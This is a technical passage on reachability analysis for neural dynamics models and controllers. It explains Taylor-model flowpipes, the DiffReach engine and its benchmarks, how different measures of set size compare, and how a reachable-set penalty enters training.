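A flowpipe is a chain of Taylor models, one for each short stretch of time. The calculation relies on the Picard operator, which takes a guess $g$ at the trajectory and returns

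$$(Pg)(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t f(g(s))\, ds$$

The exact solution is the only function that this operator leaves unchanged.

To find the polynomial, the software starts from the constant guess $g_0 = x_0$, applies the operator repeatedly, and drops terms above a chosen order. For $\dot{x} = -x$, two rounds give

$$g_1 = x_0(1 - t), \qquad g_2 = x_0\left(1 - t + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\right)$$

and $g_2$ becomes the polynomial $p$.

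To find the interval, the software guesses one and tests it. It applies the operator to $p + e$, where $e$ can be any function whose values stay in the guessed interval. In the example, the result differs from $p$ by

$$-\tfrac{1}{6}x_0 t^3 - \int_0^t e(s)\, ds$$

With $t$ at most 0.1 and $x_0$ at most 1.1, the first term lies between −0.000183 and 0. The integral's magnitude is at most a tenth of the guessed radius. If the new interval is not contained in the guess, the software enlarges the guess and tries again. In the table, the guess doubles each time.

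| Guessed interval | Interval after applying the operator | Inside the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 to 0.0001 | −0.000193 to 0.000010 | No |
| −0.0002 to 0.0002 | −0.000203 to 0.000020 | No |
| −0.0004 to 0.0004 | −0.000223 to 0.000040 | Yes |

The last guess works because the operator maps every function within 0.0004 of $p$ to a function that is also within 0.0004 of $p$. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) explains that, by Schauder's fixed-point theorem, the exact solution must then lie inside the Taylor model.

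Once a guess for the remainder interval has worked, applying the operator again can only tighten it. Applying it once more gives a remainder between −0.000187 and 0.000022. At the end of the step $p = 0.905x_0$, so the enclosure runs from 0.8143 to 0.9955, which is 0.13% wider than the exact set. The Taylor model also encloses the solution at every moment during the step.

Enlarging the guess doesn't always help. Qian and Platzer work through $\dot{x} = x^2$, starting between 1 and 1.25, over a step of one eighth. Their polynomial is $x_0 + x_0^2 t$, and their guess of ±0.125 works because the operator maps it to the interval from −0.047 to 0.082. By the same arithmetic, a guess of ±0.05 is too small, and a guess of ±5 is too large because the equation squares the error term. The solution that starts at 1.25 goes to infinity at time 0.8, so no guess can work for a step of 0.8 or longer, and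 the software has to use shorter steps.

The set reached at the end of one step is the initial set for the next. Enclosing it in a box between steps would bring back the wrapping effect, so tools carry the polynomial forward instead. The remainder intervals are still boxes, though, and they accumulate. *TERA* (2026), a Taylor-model tool, reduces the wrapping effect with shrink wrapping, which absorbs the remainder into a slightly enlarged polynomial part.

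Soundness also depends on the computer's arithmetic, because a bound rounded the wrong way can exclude a reachable state. Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two Taylor-model implementations. They propose checking each result with a small, separate proof checker, as is already done for SAT solvers (programs for logic problems). Their checker handles only differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides, so it does not cover networks with ReLU or tanh activations.

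### Faster boxes and statistical tubes

Some tools drop the polynomial to run faster. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) track only the lower and upper bounds of each coordinate. They build a system with twice as many states. A single trajectory of this system gives two opposite corners of a box that contains the reachable set at every time, so the method takes about as much computation as simulating the larger system once.

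Each bound moves at the worst-case rate on its own face of the box, so the bounds are exact for $\dot{x} = -x$. But the enclosure is always an axis-aligned box, so the wrapping effect remains. For the rotation $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$, the sides of the box grow like $e^t$, and after one full turn the box is about 535 times too wide.

*immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) implements this approach as a toolbox for JAX, a Python library that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and computes derivatives automatically.

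Gruenbacher and colleagues instead follow one trajectory from the centre of the initial set and enclose all the others in a ball or ellipsoid around it. The radius comes from a sound bound on how strongly the state depends on its starting point. They compared their tool, LRT-NG, with three others, and only LRT-NG could handle the two neural ODEs among the benchmarks.

Several of the same researchers later developed GoTube, which provides statistical rather than formal guarantees, as Shen and Chou point out. Its tubes can therefore support a claim that a collision is unlikely, but they can't rule one out.

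### The DiffReach engine

Shen and Chou presented DiffReach, a differentiable reachability engine, at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. They wanted it to be fast enough to run repeatedly during training and planning, which means computing many tubes at once on a GPU, along with their derivatives.

Ordinary Taylor models are poorly suited to GPUs because GPUs work best on fixed-size arrays, and the number of terms in a polynomial changes during the calculation and can become very large. With 12 state coordinates plus time, a polynomial of order 4 has up to 2,380 terms for each coordinate.

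DiffReach therefore fixes the shape in advance. Every Taylor model has one of two forms:

$$c + Az + I \qquad \text{or} \qquad c + Az + B\tau z + I$$

Here $z$ lists the state variables and the time $\tau$, $c$ is a constant vector, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices. The first form is affine, and the second adds the product of $\tau$ with each entry of $z$. Storage grows with the square of the number of state coordinates, whereas storing a full set of quadratic terms would grow with the cube.

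The second form loses little over a short step. In the example $\dot{x} = -x$ with starting state $x_0 = 1 + 0.1y$, where $y$ lies between −1 and 1, the polynomial has six terms. The second form can keep all of them except $0.05y\tau^2$. This term never exceeds 0.0005 in size during the step, so moving it into the interval widens the enclosure only slightly.

DiffReach bounds neural networks with CROWN, which normally returns a lower and an upper linear bound with different slopes. DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal, so the gap between the bounds is a constant interval. The network's output then has the form $c + Az + I$, which is a linear Taylor model. For a single ReLU, equal slopes give the parallel strip that zonotopes use, which can be looser than CROWN's usual pair of lines.

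CROWN also requires a box as its input, which a Taylor model is not. DiffReach therefore treats the formula $c + Az + r$ as an extra first layer of the network, whose inputs, $z$ and the remainder $r$, both range over boxes.

According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combine Taylor models with CROWN typically convert the state to a box before bounding the network. This discards the connection between the state and the action. In the earlier closed-loop example, $x' = 0.9x + u$ with $u = -0.4x$, bounding the controller separately gave a next state 0.26 wide instead of 0.1. With affine terms, the state is $1 + 0.1z$ and the action is $-0.4 - 0.04z$, so the next state is $0.5 + 0.05z$, which has the correct width of 0.1.

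For a continuous-time system with a neural controller, DiffReach first bounds the action at the start of a control interval. It then holds the action constant and computes the flowpipe over several smaller steps. The same method works if the dynamics are a neural ODE, because CROWN can bound that network as well.

### Speed and tightness

Shen and Chou ran their first benchmarks on 128 random initial sets over a horizon of 10. In the discrete-time benchmark, they used a network with three hidden layers of 96 units and compared DiffReach with a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps jointly. CROWN's tubes were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. The network had random weights, so the tightness result may not carry over to trained models.

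For continuous time, Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax on the known equations of motion of a quadrotor. immrax was slightly faster, but it returned infinite tubes in up to 95% of cases because of numerical overflow. Splitting each initial set into 64 pieces still left its tubes much looser than DiffReach's. Shen and Chou averaged immrax's volumes over the finite tubes only, so the comparison understates the difference.

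They also tested two ways of tightening DiffReach's own tubes.

| Method | Volume | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 91.94 | 0.0021 |
| Initial set in 8 pieces | 27.56 | 0.0048 |
| 20 iterations of gradient-based refinement | 18.18 | 0.1084 |

Splitting reduces the tube's volume by 70%. It takes little more than twice as long as not splitting, because the GPU bounds the pieces in parallel. Gradient-based refinement gives an even smaller tube but takes about 23 times as long as splitting.

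To test larger systems, Shen and Chou simulated a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state coordinates in total. A spring-like force pulled each quadrotor towards the centre of the swarm. With an uncertainty of 0.05 in positions and velocities, the enclosures over 100 steps were on average 1.37 times the size of the sampled sets in the position coordinates. This average excludes the other 54 coordinates. The 100,000 samples understate the reachable set, so the enclosures are on average less than 37% too large in the position coordinates. Going from one quadrotor to six raised DiffReach's runtime from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds and that of sampling from 0.26 to 2.25 seconds.

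The ten-joint arm has only 40 state coordinates, but its enclosures were looser. The enclosure of the tip's vertical position was 1.23 wide, compared with 0.63 for the samples. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the enclosure's width to 0.90 and raised the runtime from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. Tightness therefore depends on the system's structure as well as its number of coordinates.

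### Long horizons

Shen and Chou also extended the quadrotor task's horizon to five times its original length. The table gives the median tightness ratio, defined here as the enclosure's volume divided by the volume found by dense sampling.

| System | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time learned model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Continuous-time system with neural controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
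| The same, initial set in 8 pieces | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

The discrete-time model in these figures seems much easier to bound over long horizons, but the two systems also differ in other ways that could explain the gap. The discrete-time model is a small network whose state is only the quadrotor's three-dimensional position. The continuous-time system has all 12 state coordinates, uses the known equations of motion and includes a feedback controller.

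The medians also exclude every run in which the enclosure became infinite. This happened in 42% of the continuous-time runs without splitting and 24% with it. If the 42% applies at the longest horizon, the median over all runs, including the infinite ones, would be around the 86th percentile of the finite runs, so the typical result would be worse than 18.62. The excluded runs probably also explain why splitting appears to loosen the tubes at twice the horizon, since splitting makes some difficult runs finite and the median then includes them.

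The infinite sets may arise partly because the quadrotor's equations contain $\tan\theta$ and $1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pitch angle. These terms have no finite bound if the enclosure's range of pitch reaches 90 degrees, even if the quadrotor itself never tilts that far. The improvement Shen and Chou got by splitting the initial set along roll, pitch and yaw is consistent with this explanation.

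### Wide sets and Chebyshev polynomials

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near its expansion point, so its error grows as the set gets wider, and for some functions it fails completely. Xie and Alanwar give the example of $1/(1 + 25x^2)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. This function is smooth, but its Taylor series around 0 converges only for $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2, because the function becomes infinite at the complex numbers $\pm 0.2i$. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times too wide, and raising the degree widens it further.

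Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial fitted over the whole interval. At the same degree, the enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as it needs to be.

Some activation functions have the same problem. The logistic sigmoid becomes infinite at $\pm\pi i$. Over inputs from −4 to 4, its degree-10 Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 3.46, compared with 0.00044 for the Chebyshev polynomial. Xie and Alanwar prove that once an interval extends further from its centre than the nearest such singularity, raising the Taylor degree eventually makes the error grow without limit. Chebyshev polynomials work on intervals of any width, but the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the width.

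The method carries these polynomials through many steps using polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of the coefficients. The advantage of Chebyshev over Taylor polynomials is much smaller over many steps than for a single function. At degree 4, on a pendulum and two families of damped oscillators, the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could. On a mechanical benchmark with sigmoid and tanh network controllers, the factor was between 1.25 and 1.67. The sets stop improving because polynomial zonotopes of limited size cannot represent them accurately, whichever polynomials the method uses.

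Even a small gain can decide whether a proof succeeds. On two of the oscillators, the Chebyshev version proved the safety property over 100 steps, while the Taylor enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21. Xie and Alanwar chose initial sets between the limits of the two methods, so these cases don't show how often the gain would matter in practice.

The Chebyshev version did not improve on the Taylor version for ReLU networks, whose activation function has a corner instead of complex singularities. In tests on single ReLU layers, it did somewhat worse.

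## How to measure the size of a reachable set

Interval bounds, CROWN, zonotopes and Taylor models all produce a set for every time step, but an optimiser needs a single number to minimise. The many ways to turn a set into a number can rank the same two sets differently. The choice matters in training because the number determines how the model changes. In verification it mostly affects reporting, since the computed sets are the same whichever number describes them.

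### Formulas for boxes, zonotopes and ellipsoids

For a box with side lengths $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the usual measures are the volume, the log-volume and the sum of widths:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad \log V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log w_i, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The sum of widths also works for other shapes if the user first draws the smallest axis-aligned box around the set. It then goes by the name of interval norm. For a zonotope with generators $g_1, \dots, g_m$, the box has sides $w_i = 2\sum_j |g_{ij}|$, where $g_{ij}$ is the $i$-th entry of $g_j$. The interval norm is therefore twice the sum of the absolute values of all the generator entries. (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, and Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, leave out the factor of 2, which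 doesn't change which set is smaller.)

A zonotope's own volume takes much more work:

$$\text{vol}(Z) = 2^n \sum_{j_1 < \dots < j_n} \left| \det\,[\,g_{j_1} \cdots\, g_{j_n}] \right|$$

The sum runs over every choice of $n$ generators. For example, adding a third generator, $(0.5, 0.5)$, to a square with generators $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ gives three pairs. Each pair has a determinant with absolute value 0.25, so the volume is 4 × 0.75 = 3. The smallest axis-aligned box containing this set has volume 4.

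The number of determinants in the exact volume formula grows quickly with dimension. With 12 state coordinates and 200 ReLUs, a zonotope can have 212 generators after one step, which gives about $10^{19}$ determinants. The interval norm needs only the absolute values of 2,544 numbers. Lützow and colleagues avoid the exact volume even when they only evaluate finished prediction sets. Above five output dimensions, they add up the volumes of projections onto at most three coordinates.

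The F-radius of a zonotope is the Frobenius norm of its generator matrix, $\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2}$. It is quick to compute, but it depends on which generators are used to represent the set. Replacing a generator $g$ with two copies of $\tfrac{1}{2}g$ leaves the zonotope unchanged but halves that generator's contribution to the sum of squares.

In *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design*, Bird, Siefert and colleagues (2023) use a related radius that doesn't have this problem, half the diagonal of the surrounding box, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. A ball of this radius around the box's centre always contains the set. They call volume the most accurate measure of size but reject it because it takes too much computation.

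An ellipsoid is the set of points $x$ with $\|\alpha(x - c)\|_2 \le y$, where $c$ is its centre, $\alpha$ an invertible matrix that gives its shape, and $y$ a number that scales it. Its volume is

$$\text{vol}(E) = \frac{y^n}{|\det \alpha|}\, \text{vol}(B_n)$$

where $B_n$ is the ball of radius 1. Only one determinant is needed, however many steps the calculation has run.

Finally, we can measure the width of a set $S$ along a single direction, given by a unit vector $l$. The support function $\rho(l) = \max_{x \in S} l \cdot x$ gives the furthest extent of $S$ in that direction, and the width is $\rho(l) + \rho(-l)$. For a zonotope with generators $g_j$, the width is $2\sum_j |l \cdot g_j|$.

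### Sets on which the measures disagree

The table lists these measures for two boxes and for the line segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, a zonotope with the single generator $(0.5, 0.5)$. The last column gives the width in the direction $(1, -1)$.

| Set | Volume | Log-volume | Sum of widths | F-radius | Width along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 1 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Box, 0.1 by 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.1 | 5.00 | 7.14 |
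| Diagonal segment | 0 | −∞ | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |

The two boxes have the same volume. But if the coordinates are positions in metres, the long box allows the robot to be 5 metres from its predicted position. The long box's volume is no larger despite this error, because the other coordinate is known to within 5 centimetres.

Learned dynamics can easily produce long, thin boxes. Suppose a model doubles one coordinate and halves the other at every step, starting from a square of side 0.2. After ten steps the set is about 205 long and 0.0002 wide. Its volume is still 0.04, so a volume penalty is the same as at the start, although an error in the first coordinate has grown 1,024-fold.

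The diagonal segment shows the opposite problem. It arises when two coordinates share one source of error, such as the positions of a truck and its trailer when only the pair's starting point is uncertain. The distance between them is then known exactly. The sum of widths and the F-radius give the segment the same size as the whole square, even though the square allows the distance to be wrong by up to 1. The segment's volume is 0, which is no better a description because both vehicles' positions are still uncertain.

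The width sum also depends on the choice of units. Suppose a state has a position with width 0.1 metres and an angle with width 0.5 radians. The position makes up 17% of the sum in metres but 99.5% in millimetres, where its width is 100. With millimetres, an optimiser would work almost entirely on the position, although the model has not changed. The same change of units only adds a constant, $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, to the log-volume, so its gradient stays the same.

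Weights can correct the width sum. Tang and Althoff model a robot pressing on a surface. The model's outputs include positions, an angle and a contact force, and each output has its own weight in the interval norm. Bird and colleagues multiply the reachable set by a matrix of weights before measuring it, which also lets them penalise a combination of coordinates, such as an acceleration. Both methods still require someone to choose the weights.

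### What a gradient step reduces

The derivatives of the box measures with respect to one side are

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = \frac{V}{w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log V}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial w_i} = 1$$

The gradient of a box's volume is steepest along its thinnest side, which is usually the side that least needs to shrink. Volume also varies enormously in scale. A twelve-dimensional box with sides of 0.1 has volume $10^{-12}$, and one with sides of 10 has volume $10^{12}$. A volume penalty could be far larger than the prediction loss early in training and too small to matter later, so no single penalty weight would work throughout.

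Log-volume removes this problem because halving any side lowers it by $\log 2$. But it has no minimum. If a model predicts the same constant for one coordinate whatever the starting state, that side of the box has zero width and the log-volume is minus infinity. The prediction error in that coordinate gets worse but stays finite, so with any positive weight on the log-volume, the total loss can fall without limit as the model becomes useless in that coordinate. Replacing $\log w_i$ with $\log(w_i + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is small and positive, would give the log-volume a lower bound.

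The width sum can't go below zero. It has the same derivative with respect to every side, so shortening one side from 10 to 9 reduces it as much as shortening another from 1 to 0. Changes to a network's weights tend to scale widths by a factor rather than subtract a fixed amount, so in practice the widest coordinate dominates.

Late time steps can dominate for the same reason. In the scalar model $x' = ax + u$ with an initial width of 0.2, the width at step $t$ is $0.2a^t$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $0.2\,t\,a^{t-1}$. For $a = 1.1$ and a horizon of 30 steps, the last ten steps contribute 78% of the gradient of the summed widths and 55% of the gradient of the summed log-widths. Both shares exceed one third because a change in $a$ compounds over time.

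If $a = 0.9$, however, the sets shrink, and the last ten steps contribute only 23% of the gradient of the summed widths. Summing the widths therefore emphasises late steps most in models where errors grow.

### Why DiffReach sums widths and takes a logarithm

Shen and Chou add up the widths of all $n$ coordinates over all $H$ steps of each training episode, and then take a logarithm:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{t,i}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \log(1 + S)$$

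They say both choices stabilise the gradients when volumes vary widely. The derivative supports this, since the logarithm divides the gradient of $S$ by $1 + S$. Suppose one episode has $S = 1$ and another has $S = 1000$, and a training step could shrink either by 1%. The second episode would count 1000 times as much as the first without the logarithm, but only about twice as much with it.

Adding 1 before taking the logarithm makes the penalty's minimum zero. For small $S$, the penalty is close to $S$, so flattening one coordinate lowers it by only a limited amount, unlike with log-volume.

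But the logarithm acts on the total, so it only changes the balance between episodes. Within an episode, all the widths share the divisor $1 + S$, and the largest coordinates and steps dominate as they would without the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of each width separately would have evened out their influence, but it would also have put a much stronger pull on coordinates that are already narrow.

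Units matter here as well, because the formula has no weights. This is harmless for the discrete-time quadrotor model, whose state consists of three positions. In Shen and Chou's other task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and the model's state has four position coordinates and one angle. The scaling of the data then determines how much the angle counts relative to the positions. It also determines whether $S$ is large compared with 1, and so how much effect the logarithm has.

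Shen and Chou call $S$ a "tube-volume proxy", but it adds the widths of a box instead of multiplying them, so it gives 2 and 10.1 for the two boxes of equal volume above. A box with width sum $W$ has a volume of at most $(W/n)^n$, because the arithmetic mean of the widths is never smaller than their geometric mean. Small widths therefore guarantee a small volume, but a box with a small volume can still be wide in some dimensions.

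They train on widths but evaluate on the volume of the box at each step. A reduction in volume is therefore evidence that the width sum is a useful proxy, but volume magnifies the improvement. Cutting every side by 20% lowers the width sum by 20%, but lowers the volume by 49% in three dimensions and 93% in twelve.

### Evidence on the choice of measure

Lützow and colleagues compared several measures of size, though for single predictions rather than rollouts. Their method, which is related to conformal prediction, puts a zonotope around each output of a network. It scales the generators to make the zonotopes as small as possible while still containing all the recorded outputs in a calibration set. They would have preferred to minimise the volume, but it is not a convex function of the scaling factors, so they looked for costs that are linear in these factors, which makes the problem a linear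 program.

The standard choice is the interval norm. An alternative rotates the zonotope several times at random, computes the interval norm after each rotation, and adds these values to the norm of the unrotated zonotope. A unit square and its diagonal show why this could help. Each has axis-aligned widths that sum to 2, but after a 45-degree rotation the sum is 2.83 for the square and 1.41 for the diagonal, so the measure that includes rotations is smaller for the diagonal.

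On four regression data sets, with 30 networks each, the rotated cost gave the smallest sets. Lützow and colleagues describe the best result as reducing the volume by a factor of 0.66. This appears to mean that the sets shrank to 66% of their previous volume, since they measure results by the ratio of the new volume to the old. Using more than ten rotations helped little. For classification, where the aim is to include fewer wrong classes, the choice of cost made hardly any difference.

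They also tried minimising the total length of the generators. As the number of uniformly random rotations grows, the rotated cost becomes proportional to this total, so its advantage over generator length can't last. The more reliable lesson is that a measure tied to the coordinate axes can leave sets larger than necessary when the outputs are correlated.

It is unclear whether this carries over to dynamics models. In Lützow and colleagues' problem, the network is fixed, and the sets can't shrink too far because they must contain the data. A reachability penalty changes the model itself, and only the prediction loss keeps it from shrinking the sets too far. Shen and Chou train dynamics models but report results for only one measure. Neither paper compares measures as penalties on a dynamics model, so the arguments from gradients are a better guide here than either paper's experiments.

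### Changing the shape of the enclosure

A better enclosing shape can also give a smaller number without changing the model. Harapanahalli and Coogan, in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, use normotopes, which have the same formula as the ellipsoid above but allow other norms. With the maximum norm, for example, a normotope is a box that the matrix $\alpha$ can stretch, shear and rotate.

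The matrix can change over time in any smooth way the user chooses. An equation for the scaling factor $y$ then expands or contracts the set as needed, so the result is always an enclosure. A poor choice of $\alpha$ makes the enclosure larger, but it remains sound.

Harapanahalli and Coogan treat this choice as a control problem that minimises only the log-volume at the final time. Each iteration simulates the enclosure forwards, works backwards from the final volume to compute how earlier changes in shape affected it, and adjusts those changes. The user can stop after any iteration, and the result is a valid enclosure over the whole horizon if that iteration's simulation reached the end.

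Log-volume is a safe objective to minimise when computing an enclosure for a fixed system, despite the problem it causes in training. The enclosure must contain the system's reachable set, so it can't collapse in one direction unless the reachable set does.

One test of the method used a robot arm with four state coordinates over a 10-second horizon. The initial set had 2.5 times the radius, and therefore 39 times the volume, of the largest set in an earlier comparison. At first the enclosure blew up before the end of the horizon. After five iterations it covered the full 10 seconds, and 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds of computing time.

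In their second example, a two-dimensional oscillator, the method minimised only the final volume. After 1,500 iterations, it had made the enclosure larger than necessary at earlier times in exchange for a smaller set at the end. Minimising only the final volume suits a proof that the system reaches a goal region by the final time, but it would be a poor choice if there were an obstacle halfway.

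### True spread and looseness

A large enclosure can mean that the model's states really do spread out, or that the bound is loose. The tightness ratio separates the two:

$$\text{size}(E_t) = \text{size}(R_t) \times \frac{\text{size}(E_t)}{\text{size}(R_t)}$$

Here $E_t$ is the enclosure at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the exact reachable set. The fraction is the tightness ratio, which is 1 for an exact bound. In the earlier closed-loop example, where the analyst bounded the controller separately, the ratio was 17.6 after three steps, and all of the enclosure's growth came from looseness.

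A reachability penalty acts on the product, so training can reduce the penalty by making the model contract or by making it easier to bound. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) train classifiers to have small output enclosures and point out that most verification methods become more conservative as the sets they propagate get larger. Reducing the true spread at one step can therefore also tighten the bounds at later steps.

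If the bounds are loose enough, however, the penalty can make the true reachable set larger. Suppose a model predicts the change in the state, so that $x' = x + g(x)$, with $g(x) = -kx$ and $k$ between 0 and 1. A set of width $w$ shrinks to $(1-k)w$, so raising $k$ makes the true set smaller. The interval method bounds $x$ and $g(x)$ separately and gets a width of $(1+k)w$, so gradient descent on that width would lower $k$ and enlarge the true set. Methods that keep the link between $x$ and $g(x)$, as DiffReach does with its affine terms, avoid this error in the linear case.

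The ratio also depends on the measure. If an enclosure is 10% too wide in every coordinate, its width ratio is 1.1 in any dimension, but its volume ratio is 1.33 in three dimensions, 3.1 in twelve and about 955 in 72. Taking the $n$-th root of the volume ratio gives the average excess per side, which helps when comparing systems with different numbers of coordinates.

Measuring the excess per side changes how Shen and Chou's long-horizon results compare. At five times the original horizon, the median volume ratio was 1.89 for the discrete-time model, whose state has three coordinates, and 18.62 for the continuous-time system, whose state has 12. If the volumes cover all the coordinates, the average excess per side is nearly the same, at 24% and 28% respectively. At the original horizon, the continuous-time bounds were tighter, at 5% against 10%. The continuous-time system's main weakness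 is its infinite enclosures, which the medians leave out.

Researchers usually divide the enclosure's size by the size of a sampled set instead of the exact one, which overstates how loose the enclosure is. With 64 uniform samples from a twelve-dimensional box, the samples' bounding box has on average 69% of the true volume. Even a perfect enclosure of the initial set would then get a ratio of around 1.5.

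When Shen and Chou evaluate their trained models, they use 64 samples per initial set and simulate them with the true dynamics rather than the learned model. The comparison therefore combines the looseness of the bound, sampling error, and the difference in spread between the model and the real system. Suppose the real system is $x' = 0.9x$ and the model has learned $x' = 0.8x$. After three steps, the model's exact reachable set is only 70% as wide as the real one. A bound 1.42 times as wide as the model's reachable set would then look perfect, because its looseness cancels the model's error. Measuring how tight the bound is requires simulating the samples with the learned model. Samples from the real system instead test whether the bound is about the right size for predicting that system.

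### Width towards the unsafe set

A safety check usually depends on a small part of the enclosure's surface. If the unsafe region is everything with $l \cdot x \ge b$, the enclosure proves safety when $\rho(l) < b$. The enclosure's extent in other directions does not affect the result. Bird and colleagues use the same test for a safe region with flat faces, where the set must satisfy one such inequality for each face.

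Suppose a quadrotor flies beside a wall at $x_1 = 1$. Its enclosure is centred at $x_1 = 0.8$ and extends 0.25 to either side in $x_1$ and 1.0 up and down in $x_2$. The enclosure reaches $x_1 = 1.05$, so the safety check fails. Halving the vertical width would cut the sum of the widths from 2.5 to 1.5, but the check would still fail. Reducing the extent in $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.19 would make the quadrotor provably safe, but would lower the sum by less than 5%. A penalty on the sum would therefore fall about eight times as much for the change that leaves the check failing.

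Sometimes it is worth letting the set grow in one direction to keep it within a limit in another. Bird and colleagues optimised a car's suspension and its controller together, with a safety limit of 0.5 metres on the suspension's travel in either direction. For comparison, they added a standard feedback controller to a design that other researchers had optimised for a single road disturbance. That design's reachable set exceeded the limit. The set for their own design stayed within it but extended further in tyre deflection, which had no limit.

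They could do this because they knew the constraint in advance. A learned dynamics model often has to serve many plans, with obstacles whose positions are unknown during training. A global measure such as the width sum is then a reasonable compromise, but a smaller value doesn't guarantee that a particular safety check will pass.

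## Penalising the size of the reachable set during training

The training objective adds a multiple of the enclosure's size to the prediction loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{reach}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $L_{\text{reach}}$ measures the size of the enclosures around the model's reachable tube, for example by their widths. The penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ controls the trade-off between prediction error and the size of these enclosures. The weights change at every training step, so the software has to compute new enclosures each time.

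Suppose the true coefficient in the scalar model $x' = ax + u$ is 0.9. The prediction loss is $(a - 0.9)^2$ and the penalty is $\log(1 + S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the widths over three steps from an initial width of 0.2. The total loss is lowest at $a = 0.866$ when $\lambda = 0.1$, and at $a = 0.8965$ when $\lambda = 0.01$. Even a tiny $\lambda$ moves the coefficient away from its true value, because the prediction loss has zero slope at $a = 0.9$ while the penalty still falls as $a$ gets smaller.

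Many settings of a neural network's weights fit a finite data set about equally well, so the penalty can favour those that give smaller enclosures of the reachable set, with little loss of accuracy.

### From a width back to the weights

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight. Let $E_t$ be the list of numbers that describes the enclosure at step $t$, such as the limits of a box or the centre and generators of a zonotope. The software computes each enclosure from the one before it:

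$$E_t = F(E_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, \theta)$$

The same weights act at every step. A weight therefore affects the width at step 3 directly, and also through the enclosures at steps 1 and 2. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, collects all these effects in one backward sweep. Let $S_t$ be the sum of the widths at step $t$, and let $p_t$ be the derivative of the total $S$ with respect to $E_t$, including the effect of $E_t$ on all later steps. Then

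$$p_H = \frac{\partial S_H}{\partial E_H}, \qquad p_t = \frac{\partial S_t}{\partial E_t} + \left(\frac{\partial E_{t+1}}{\partial E_t}\right)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dS}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_t\right)^{\!\top} p_t$$

In the scalar model only the width matters, and $w_t = a\,w_{t-1}$. For $a = 0.9$ and three steps, the backward sweep gives $p_3 = 1$, then $p_2 = 1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, then $p_1 = 1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 2.71$. The direct effect of $a$ on each width is the previous width, so the derivative of $S$ is

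$$2.71 \times 0.2 + 1.9 \times 0.18 + 1 \times 0.162 = 1.046$$

Just over half of this comes from the first step, because the width it produces carries over into both later sets. The logarithm then divides the result by $1 + S = 1.488$.

Loose bounds distort this gradient as well as the computed size of the reachable set. In the earlier example $x' = x - kx$ with $k = 0.1$, the interval method's backward sweep multiplies the gradient by 17.4 over 30 steps, whereas the correct factor is 0.042.

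Inside the network, the gradient depends on the type of bound. An interval bound turns the radius $r$ into $|W|r$ at a linear layer, so the derivative of an output radius with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $r_j$ times the sign of $W_{ij}$. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero, most strongly where the layer's input is most uncertain. An unstable ReLU passes on only the gradient of its upper limit, since its lower limit is fixed at 0, and a ReLU that is always off passes on no gradient. With zonotopes and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ also depends on the weights of earlier layers, which adds terms to the gradient.

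### DiffReach's training loop

Shen and Chou train their discrete-time models with the following steps.

1. Cut the recordings into episodes, each with a starting state, the actions that followed and the states that resulted.
2. At every training iteration, set the current horizon $T$ and radius $\epsilon$ from a schedule, and draw a random batch of episodes.
3. Roll the model out from each recorded starting state under the recorded actions, and add up the squared errors with weights that increase over time.
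4. Put a box of radius $\epsilon$ around the same starting state, and compute an enclosure for every step under the same actions.
5. Add up the widths of the enclosures over all coordinates and steps to get $S$, and take $\log(1 + S)$.
6. Divide the prediction loss by the number of episodes and by $T$, and divide the penalty by the number of episodes.
7. Add $\lambda$ times the penalty to the prediction loss, and update the weights.

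Step 6 averages the prediction loss over time but sums the widths, so a longer horizon makes the penalty larger relative to the prediction loss. If the widths stay constant, $S$ is ten times larger over ten steps than over one, while the average prediction error need not change. A smaller radius counteracts this by shrinking every width.

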